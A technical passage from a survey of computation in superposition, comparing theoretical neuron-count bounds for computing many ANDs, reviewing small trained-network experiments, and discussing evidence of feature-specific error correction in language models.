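For linear readouts, a counting argument gives a stronger limit and doesn't need the conjecture. Suppose the m′ ANDs use separate pairs of inputs. If activity is unlimited, all 2^(m′) combinations of true and false ANDs can occur. A readout with error below 1/2 separates true from false at a hyperplane in the d-dimensional space of activations. If d is less than m′, then m′ hyperplanes divide that space into fewer than 2^(m′) regions, so the readouts can't produce at least one of the combinations. The layer therefore needs at least m′ neurons, as many as the naive layer. If at most s inputs are active, at most s/2 of these ANDs can be true, and the same argument gives a lower bound of only about s/2 neurons.

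## How the neuron counts compare and what each one counts

The widths in the earlier sections range from a power of log m to about m²/2, but they don't all measure the same thing. The table puts them in common notation. In the outputs column, "read" means each AND has its own readout from the layer, and "written" means the network encodes the ANDs as new features for the next layer.

| Construction | Task | Inputs superposed | Outputs | Error guarantee | Active features | Width |
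|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive layer | m′ chosen ANDs | No | One neuron each | Exact | No limit | m′ |
| Random groups | All m(m − 1)/2 ANDs | Only if the groups are the encoding | Read | Within ε, every input | At most s, fixed | Õ(1/ε²) |
| Gaussian weights | All m(m − 1)/2 ANDs | Optional | Read | Within ε, every input | Exactly s, fixed | Õ(1/ε²) |
| Decoding, then random groups | All m(m − 1)/2 ANDs | Yes, in random directions | Read | Within a fixed ε, every input | At most s, fixed | Õ(m^(2/3)) |
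| AND and correction layers | A circuit with m gates per level | Yes | Written | Within Õ(√(s/d)), nearly every input | At most s at every level | Õ(m^(2/3)·s²) |
| Input and output channels | m′ chosen ANDs | Yes | Written | Exact codes, every input | At most 2 | O(√m′·log m′) |
| Lower bound | Every ordered list of m′ ANDs | Yes | Written | Allows some wrong outputs | At most 2 | Ω(√(m′·log m′)) |

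The Ω in the last row means that the width must grow at least this fast. The four rows from random groups to correction layers come from Hänni and colleagues, and the last two rows come from Adler and Shavit. The thresholds from Li and colleagues don't belong in the table because they count only the dimensions of the stored vector.

### Readable and written outputs

Two results in the table seem to contradict each other. One layer can make all 5 × 10¹¹ ANDs of a million features readable with a width that grows only as a power of log m, but a network that computes just a million chosen ANDs needs a width of at least about √m′. Adler and Shavit note that the earlier algorithm, on its own version of the task, uses a smaller width than their lower bound.

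The two results differ in where they store the information that identifies each AND. Picking one pair out of 5 × 10¹¹ takes about 39 bits. The random-group layer's weights don't contain this information, because they are the same for every pair. The readout for "k AND l" supplies it by listing the neurons that connect to both features. Each AND has its own readout with d weights, and the width doesn't include these weights.

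In a deep network, the next layer needs the ANDs as features of a d-dimensional vector. The network has to read each AND and write it onto a code, and these two steps merge into a single d × d matrix. A million separate readouts would have a million times d weights, but after merging they have to fit into d² weights. The readouts specify about 39 million bits in total, so d has to be in the thousands if each weight holds only a few bits.

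The noise leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a Gaussian layer reads every AND with a typical error of 0.1, and a neuron in the new encoding belongs to the codes of 1,000 ANDs. The neuron adds up 1,000 errors, which come to about 3 even with random signs and hide a signal of 1. Reducing the total to 0.3 requires readings ten times as accurate, and therefore a hundred times as many neurons, since the width grows as 1/ε². As m′ grows, each neuron belongs to the codes of more ANDs, so the readings must be more accurate. A fixed ε is enough only if each neuron in the next layer uses a few ANDs.

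Adler and Shavit prove their parameter bound for all four combinations of superposed or non-superposed inputs and outputs. Their neuron bound also assumes that the matrices are d × d. Separate readouts instead form an m′ × d matrix, whose m′·d weights can hold the required m′·log m′ bits once d is of order log m′. The layers with polylogarithmic width therefore satisfy the parameter bound.

Apollo Research's *Circuits in Superposition* similarly concludes that the number of small networks that fit into a large one depends on the small networks' total parameter count rather than their neuron count. In August 2025, Apollo Research reported errors in some of the paper's mathematics but said they changed the high-level conclusions very little.

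### The counting argument

To prove the lower bound, Adler and Shavit fix a set of m′ pairs and consider every order in which a network might have to output their ANDs. Each of the m′! orders defines a different function, and one architecture must compute all of these functions with only its parameters changing.

Anyone who has the parameters can then recover the order of the list by running the network on m′ test inputs, each with the two features of one pair active. Exactly one AND is true on each test, and its position in the output gives that pair's position in the list. Different orders therefore need different parameters, and for most orders the parameters need about log₂(m′!) bits, which grows as m′·log m′. For a million ANDs this is 18.5 million bits. The argument holds for any activation functions and connections.

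Converting bits into neurons also requires assuming a constant number of d × d matrices and a constant number of bits per weight. The width must then be at least of order √(m′·log m′), so d neurons can compute at most O(d²/log d) ANDs. With two matrices and four bits per weight, a million ANDs need at least 1,500 neurons. The earlier estimate for input and output channels was about 55,000, so the gap at this size is much larger than the theoretical factor of √(log m′), which is 3.7.

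The assumption about precision matters because a few weights with unlimited precision could hold all the information. Adler and Shavit show that their own network needs only a constant average number of bits per weight. If all codes share one approximate scale, each entry of a merged matrix is that scale times the number of features that link one neuron to another. With a million ANDs and 13,816 neurons, that number averages 1, so a variable-length code takes about two bits per entry. The matrix that writes the outputs then takes about 380 million bits, roughly ten times the 39 million needed to specify an ordered list of a million ANDs. Weights in a fixed-length format need O(log log m′) bits each.

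The bound also tolerates some wrong outputs. If the network may fail on 10% of the test inputs, Adler and Shavit count only orders that differ from one another on more than 20% of those inputs, much as an error-correcting code keeps its codewords far apart. At least (0.8·m′)! orders remain, and distinguishing them still takes 14.5 million bits for a million ANDs.

The choice of test inputs matters. If the test used all 5 × 10¹¹ pairs of a million features, a network that always output zeros would be wrong on only two in a million of them.

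Networks that memorise the right answer for every input give an upper limit on the number of neurons needed. Known constructions memorise Q arbitrary input–output pairs with about √Q neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. With two active features out of a million, this is about 700,000 neurons. Lower bounds for memorisation don't apply to ANDs, because a list of ANDs can't produce every possible table of answers.

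### What the lower bound does not cover

The bound does not apply to a single fixed function. The list "1 AND 2, 3 AND 4, 5 AND 6, ..." follows a short rule, so a short description of the weights may be enough. The universal AND is also a single function, and its layer needs no mixing weights when the random groups are the encoding. Shi and colleagues therefore state the result as a limit on networks that can compute every task in a family.

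A trained language model also computes only one function, so Adler and Shavit suggest applying the argument to the architecture before training. They imagine training it on many different shuffles of a corpus of r words. If sufficiently different shuffles always produced sufficiently different functions, the parameters would need on the order of r·log r bits. They don't try to prove this premise, and it can't hold for every network. A trillion words would require about 38 trillion bits, but 100 billion 16-bit weights hold only 1.6 trillion, so a network of that size would have to compute the same function after many different shuffles.

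**Unordered outputs** weaken the bound by an amount that depends on the length of the list. If only the set of ANDs matters, the factor m′! disappears, but the network must still encode which pairs are in the set. Choosing a million pairs out of 5 × 10¹¹ takes about 20 million bits, slightly more than ordering them. If the list contains half of all pairs, the requirement falls to about two bits per AND. If it contains every pair, there is only one possible set, so the bound is zero. If the network may also err on fewer than one in eight test inputs, Adler and Shavit prove only that, for lists of at most half of all pairs, the parameters need a number of bits proportional to m′.

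A deep network can avoid the overhead of ordering at one level by leaving each AND with whatever code the layer gives it. The next layer's weights must then store which code belongs to which AND.

### Code density and the gap between d^1.5 and d²

Of the two constructions that write their outputs, the one with correction layers can handle about d^1.5 features in d dimensions, while the one with input and output channels can handle nearly d². Most of the difference comes from the connection probability p, which sets how many neurons a feature's code contains.

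With random signs, the typical error of each reading is √(s/d) at any density, because shorter codes overlap less often but each overlap shifts a reading by more. The earlier estimate of √(pms/d) for the noise at a neuron therefore applies at both densities.

- With p near 1/√d, the noise is √(ms/d^1.5). It stays below 1 as long as m is below d^1.5/s.
- With p near (log m)/d, the noise is √(ms·log m)/d. The limit rises to d²/(s·log m).

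The following widths keep the typical noise at 1/4 when two features are active:

| Features | p = 1/√d | p = (ln m)/d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 101,000 | 21,000 |
| 1 billion | 10.1 million | 814,000 |

Keeping the noise below 1/4 at every neuron would require several times these widths.

Adler and Shavit's codes have no signs, so the average noise is msp² instead. With short codes, this still allows nearly d² features. But with p = 1/√d, the noise is ms/d, and the features could hardly outnumber the dimensions. The correction layer's longer codes therefore need random signs.

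The main drawback of sparser codes is that not every pair of features can be combined in place. At p = 1/√d, two codes share one neuron on average, and a logarithmic increase in p ensures that every pair shares at least one. Most pairs of short codes share none, so the weights must bring the two inputs of each wanted AND together in an output channel. The layer then computes only a chosen list of ANDs.

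The limit of d^1.5 also appears inside Adler and Shavit's network. Its long input channels work for up to about 2m′^(3/4) inputs. Ignoring logarithmic factors, d is about √m′, so m′^(3/4) is about d^1.5. The network can still compute nearly d² ANDs because each of these inputs takes part in many of them.

Sparser codes also give less accurate readings in the worst case. For the million features in the table, one shared neuron shifts a reading by 0.07 with short codes and by 0.003 with long ones. Losing one neuron has an effect of the same size.

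A network with short codes therefore has to use thresholds to restore exact bits. The limit of about 1/√d on the accuracy of linear readouts doesn't prevent this because, as *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* points out, the limit applies to estimating a feature's value, and thresholding only requires detecting whether the feature is present.

### What the logarithms do at real sizes

The Õ notation hides powers of log m, and at realistic sizes these can matter more than the rest of a formula. The table compares several widths for making every pairwise AND of a million features readable with ε = 0.1. The formulas use natural logarithms and set all unspecified constants to 1.

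| Basis for the width | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Naive layer, m(m − 1)/2 | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| Proof sketch of Theorem 1, log⁸m/ε² | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |
| Tighter use of the same error bounds, log⁴m/ε² | 3.6 million |
| Direct calculation for three active features | 515,000 |

With natural logarithms, the formula in the proof sketch saves only about three quarters of the naive layer's neurons, even though it grows as a power of log m and the naive width grows as m². The saving is small because the factor log⁸m alone is about 1.3 billion. Below about 390,000 features, the formula exceeds the naive width. With logarithms to base 2, it gives 2.5 × 10¹² neurons, five times as many as the naive layer.

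The construction needs far fewer neurons than the bound. The direct calculation, with the same random groups and a connection probability suited to the size, gives a count about 250,000 times smaller than the formula does.

Logarithms also affect the comparison between m^(2/3) and √m′·log m′. When m = m′, √m′·ln m′ grows more slowly, but it is the smaller of the two only when m is above about 24 million. For a million features and a million ANDs, m^(2/3) is 10,000 and √m′·ln m′ is 13,816.

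But the Õ in front of m^(2/3) omits an unspecified number of logarithmic factors. For a million ANDs, one factor of ln m would raise the count from 10,000 neurons to 138,000, and two would raise it to 1.9 million, which is more than the naive layer needs.

### Criticisms of the earlier work

Adler and Shavit criticise the January 2024 post, *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, for putting only the neurons in superposition and leaving the inputs and outputs on separate coordinates. They also object that errors accumulate, so its method works for only one layer, and that the post has no lower bounds.

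Hänni and colleagues answer much of this in their August 2024 paper. They allow superposed inputs, and their correction layers write superposed outputs and stop errors from accumulating. A July 2024 note at the top of the post announces this extension to circuits of arbitrary depth.

Adler and Shavit treat the August paper as concurrent with their own. They describe it as computing pairwise ANDs of superposed inputs with polynomially many layers. The polynomial refers to the depth of the circuits that the network can emulate. Each level of a circuit takes only a few layers, so a single list of ANDs does not need a very deep network.

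Adler and Shavit's remaining objections are that the width of m^(2/3), with its unspecified logarithmic factors, is well above √m′·log m′, and that the paper proves no lower bound. Both objections are correct. Hänni and colleagues state the d² limit in their appendix without proving it, and Adler and Shavit give a proof for lists of ANDs.

Adler and Shavit also believe theirs is the first provably correct algorithm for computing a non-trivial function wholly in superposition. The written proofs support this claim, because the August paper doesn't include the repairs its deep construction needs.

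The August paper is stronger in other respects. The width it requires grows much more slowly with the number of active features. It also proves that random weights make pairwise ANDs readable, which Adler and Shavit call important but don't attempt to prove.

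## Whether trained networks arrive at these constructions

The constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent finds them. Three studies trained small networks on the universal AND or on related tasks, and each found a different pattern of weights.

### Dense weights for the universal AND

Newgas trained networks on the universal AND task itself. The standard network had 1,000 ReLU neurons and 100 boolean inputs, each on its own coordinate, with exactly three active at a time. Other runs used between 20 and 10,000 neurons. A trainable linear readout estimated each of the 4,950 pairwise ANDs. Because true ANDs are rare on sparse inputs, the squared-error loss gave equal weight to three groups of pairs, those with two, one and no active inputs. Training also included weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights.

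At almost every width, the network learned the two-valued weights described earlier, arranged randomly. Each weight was typically 0.1 with probability 0.75 and −0.25 otherwise. Unlike in the random-group layer, no weight is close to 0, so every neuron responds to every input and contributes to every AND. The average weight is close to 0, so interference from other active features tends to cancel.

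With 10,000 neurons, the network could have used a separate neuron to compute each AND without errors, but it still learned the dense layer. Weight decay is one likely reason. Putting a total weight w on one neuron adds w² to the penalty, while spreading it evenly over n neurons adds only w²/n.

Newgas also argues that the dense layer is more accurate. The variance of its readings is of order s²/d, compared with s/(√d·log²m) for the random groups, so its variance is lower when s is below √d/log²m. That condition can't explain the standard run, because with natural logarithms and all constants set to 1 it requires fewer than 1.5 active features, and the network had three. At this size, the theorem's formula for the random groups gives a connection probability of 0.67, which is too high to be called sparse. However, the comparison of variances leaves out the random groups' mean error of up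 to (s − 1)p, and including it would favour the dense layer.

The solution began to break down at about ten active features, especially when the layer had no more neurons than inputs. Some networks then left their first-layer weights at the initial random values and relied on the readout. Others output a linear estimate of "x AND y", roughly 0.4(x + y), instead of computing it. For an estimate of this form, a multiplier of 0.4 minimises squared error when pairs with zero, one and two active features count equally.

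### Matching signs for a chosen list of ANDs

Adler and colleagues tested whether gradient descent produces output channels, in which both inputs of an AND connect to the same neurons. Their first network had 16 inputs, 16 ReLU neurons and one output, which had to be true if any of eight ANDs was true. Each input belonged to one AND, and two to six inputs were active.

They identified codes from the signs of the weights, without looking at activations. They selected the neurons with a positive weight to the output, whose activity counts as evidence that some AND is true. On these neurons, the two inputs of each AND had almost identical weights. For example, both inputs of "3 AND 11" had positive weights on neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, and both inputs of "9 AND 13" on neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14. On neurons with a negative output weight, the two inputs usually had opposite signs. These neurons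 respond when only one of the two inputs is active, and push the output towards false. The designed output channels have no counterpart to these neurons.

Adler and colleagues could recover the formula from the first-layer weights alone by pairing each input with the one whose weights had the most similar absolute values. This almost always recovered all the ANDs when the network had enough training data to be accurate.

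Larger experiments used 32 inputs, 16 to 64 neurons and lists of 2 to 64 four-input ANDs. A neuron counted as part of an AND's code if its output weight and all four input weights were positive. With 64 neurons and four ANDs, the average code had 14 neurons. Chance would give about 2, since roughly 32 neurons would have a positive output weight and one in 16 of those would have four positive input weights. In a run with 32 neurons and four ANDs, the codes formed within the first two passes through the training data.

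But these networks didn't really compute in superposition, as Adler and colleagues acknowledge. At all three sizes, errors began to appear when the number of ANDs reached the number of neurons. By then the average code had shrunk to about two neurons. Adler and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to a packing limit, which for 32 inputs, d neurons and m′ ANDs allows about 2d/m′ neurons per code. The limit isn't strict, because it ignores positive weights that several ANDs share. Random signs alone would give each AND about d/32 neurons regardless of m′, which exceeds 2d/m′ when there are more than 64 ANDs.

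Adding outputs gave a similar result. With 32 neurons and eight ANDs per output, a network with two outputs got both right on 97% of test inputs, and one with three outputs got all three right on 95%. With four outputs there were as many ANDs as neurons, and the error rate rose to about a third.

A network trained on a pattern-matching task came closer to superposition. It had 128 inputs and 128 neurons, and had to detect four consecutive ones, which can start in 125 places. The codes for these 125 patterns used only 70 neurons, and each pattern used about 13 of them. A simple decoder that used only the codes found the exact set of patterns in 83% of test inputs, although the network had been trained only to detect whether any pattern was present.

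### Sparse codes under a fourth-power loss

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Francisco Ferreira da Silva and Stefan Heimersheim trained 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, a task with no ANDs. Each input is 0 with probability 98% and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1, so two inputs are nonzero on average.

When trained with squared error, the network computed half of the features and ignored the rest. When trained with the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of the solution that computes only half. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also produced shared solutions. Higher powers penalise large errors more heavily. For example, one error of 1 and a hundred errors of 0.1 have the same total squared error, but their fourth powers add up to 1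 and 0.01. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2025) attributes the apparent success of an earlier squared-loss version of the model to an unintended mixing of the inputs in its training targets.

In the fourth-power network, each feature has weights of about 0.34 on five to seven neurons and about −0.02 on the others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether these neurons act as a code by moving one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons. In every case, the largest output became the second feature. Once each feature's neurons are known, three numbers describe most of the network: the weight on a feature's own neurons, the weight on the others, and the scale of the readout. A network built from this description has a loss only 13% higher than the trained network's.

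They call the match with the random codes of Hänni and colleagues "suggestive rather than exact". Both the trained and random codes overlap and have nearly two-valued weights, but the trained codes are much more regular. Each neuron serves 10 to 12 features, whereas with random connections this number would have a standard deviation of about 3. The regularity matters, since random codes gave a loss 90% above the trained network's, while designed codes with even loads and small overlaps came within 12% of it.

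The tasks differ more than the codes do, since no output in this network depends on two features. Two codes share only about half a neuron on average, so many pairs share none. For those pairs, the averaging readout of the random-group layer would have no neurons to average.

The network is also too small to show which theoretical code length training produces. For 50 neurons and two active features, the correction layer's formula √(d/s) gives 5 and Adler and Shavit's ln m gives 4.6. With 500 neurons and 1,000 features, the formulas would give about 16 and 7. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network of that size, but checked only that its errors were evenly spread.

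### Why the outcomes differ

| | Newgas | Adler and colleagues, larger experiments | Fourth-power network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Every pairwise AND | OR of a chosen list of ANDs | ReLU of each input |
| Inputs | 100, boolean | 32, boolean | 100, continuous |
| Active inputs | 3 | 4 to 6 | 2 on average |
| Outputs | One per AND | One for the whole list | One per input |
| Loss | Weighted squared error, with weight decay | Error on a true-or-false label | Fourth power of the error |
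| Weights found | Dense, no visible pairing | Dense, with matching signs within each AND | Sparse |

The first two results conflict less than they seem to. Nearly half of the first-layer weights in the networks of Adler and colleagues are positive and most of the rest are negative, so their codes are also dense. Unlike in the other result, the inputs of an AND have matching signs.

The readout probably explains that difference. Newgas gives each AND its own readout, with a separate weight for each neuron. This readout can pick out any pair from an unstructured layer, just as it can from a layer with random weights. In the networks of Adler and colleagues, all the ANDs share one output weight per neuron. These shared weights can't specify which inputs belong together, so the first layer's weights have to specify the pairs.

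The sparse codes have several possible causes. Computing each input's ReLU doesn't require any two features to share a neuron, so overlap only adds interference, which short codes reduce. The universal AND does require every pair of features to share some neurons. Newgas also used weight decay, which favours dense weights, while the training description for the fourth-power network doesn't include weight decay.

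There is strong evidence that the loss matters, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed only its exponent. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* reports the same difference between losses in 400 small trained networks. With the best linear readout, mean squared interference was 19 to 32 times the theoretical minimum under squared loss and 1.0002 times the minimum under fourth-power loss. Random codes also come within 0.05% of the minimum, so the low ratio doesn't show that training found an unusually good arrangement. Squared loss doesn't always prevent features from sharing neurons, since they did so in Newgas's networks, which also used it. These comparisons show when features share neurons, but not whether the shared codes are sparse or dense.

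Input sparsity matters in Newgas's experiments, where the dense solution begins to fail at about ten active features. It is less likely to explain the difference between dense and sparse codes, because the standard run and the fourth-power network had similar numbers of active inputs.

The boolean constructions use rounding, which can turn a reading of 0.1 into 0. This doesn't work for continuous features, because 0.1 may be the true value. The fourth-power network instead shrinks all its active outputs to about 81% of their correct size, which also shrinks the interference. But continuous inputs alone don't determine the code. *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (Gibson, 2026) trained a small ReLU network to identify the active items rather than return their values, and it also learned sparse two-valued codes.

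None of the three studies varied the task, readout and loss separately. A more direct test of output channels would be to train a network to compute a chosen list of ANDs, with more ANDs than neurons and a separate target for each AND, and to require the next layer to use the results.

### Signs of error correction in language models

These networks all have one hidden layer, so they don't need the rounding layers that keep a deep construction accurate. The evidence on error correction comes from language models.

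In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (July 2024), Heimersheim and Mendel tested two predictions from the theory. The first is that small changes to a real activation vector should have little effect on later layers. The range of small changes with little effect is called an activation plateau. The second is that changes towards a feature's direction should have more effect than others. Heimersheim and Mendel perturbed an early layer of GPT-2 small and measured the change near the output.

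Follow-up work supported the first prediction more clearly than the second. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that artificial vectors assembled from a sparse autoencoder's features lack the plateaus that surround real activations. But Lee (2024) showed that the original comparison of directions was flawed, because its baseline directions involved subtracting the original activation.

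Plateaus alone don't show that a network treats features differently from other directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by comparing pairs of candidate feature directions with mixtures of the two. They rotated an activation vector at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B towards each direction, keeping its length fixed, and recorded how far it had to move before the second-to-last layer changed by a set amount. If x and y are the components of a mixture, each divided by the distance needed in that direction alone, the points where the plateau ends roughly follow

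xᵖ + yᵖ = 1.

If p = 2, only the overall size of the rescaled change matters. If p is above 2, a mixture has to move further than either pure direction. They argue that p = 2 can't be enough for error correction in superposition, because the response is then a quadratic function, which can't favour more directions than the vector has dimensions.

The last column below converts each mean exponent into the extra distance for an equal mixture, 2^(1/2 − 1/p) − 1.

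| Directions | Mean exponent (95% interval) | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 6.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 4.3% |
| Directions optimised for a large downstream effect | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 3.3% |
| Differences between random prompts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 0.8% |
| Random directions | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 0.5% |

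The effect is small but consistent. For the matched-prompt directions, the mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across six language models and many changes of layer, threshold and measurement. Rotating the directions away from the candidates steadily lowered the exponent towards 2.

An ideal rounding step would produce a much larger effect. Suppose a change raises one feature's reading by t, and the output rises from 0 at t = 1/3 to 1 at t = 2/3, reaching halfway at t = 1/2. An equal mixture of two features raises each reading by t/√2, so the output moves as far only when t is about 0.64, which is 28% larger. That corresponds to an exponent of about 7.

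Part of the gap may come from using directions that only approximate the true features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested a small denoising network with known features, random weights and two tuned scale factors. Its exponents were 3 to 3.4 for the true features, but only 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. The candidate directions in a language model could be at least that far from the true features.

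Mechanisms other than feature-specific correction could also explain the measurements. The model may have learned a general robustness to small changes, or it may return unusual activations to a curved surface on which normal ones lie, without using fixed feature directions. In preliminary experiments, searching for the directions with the highest exponents also found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.
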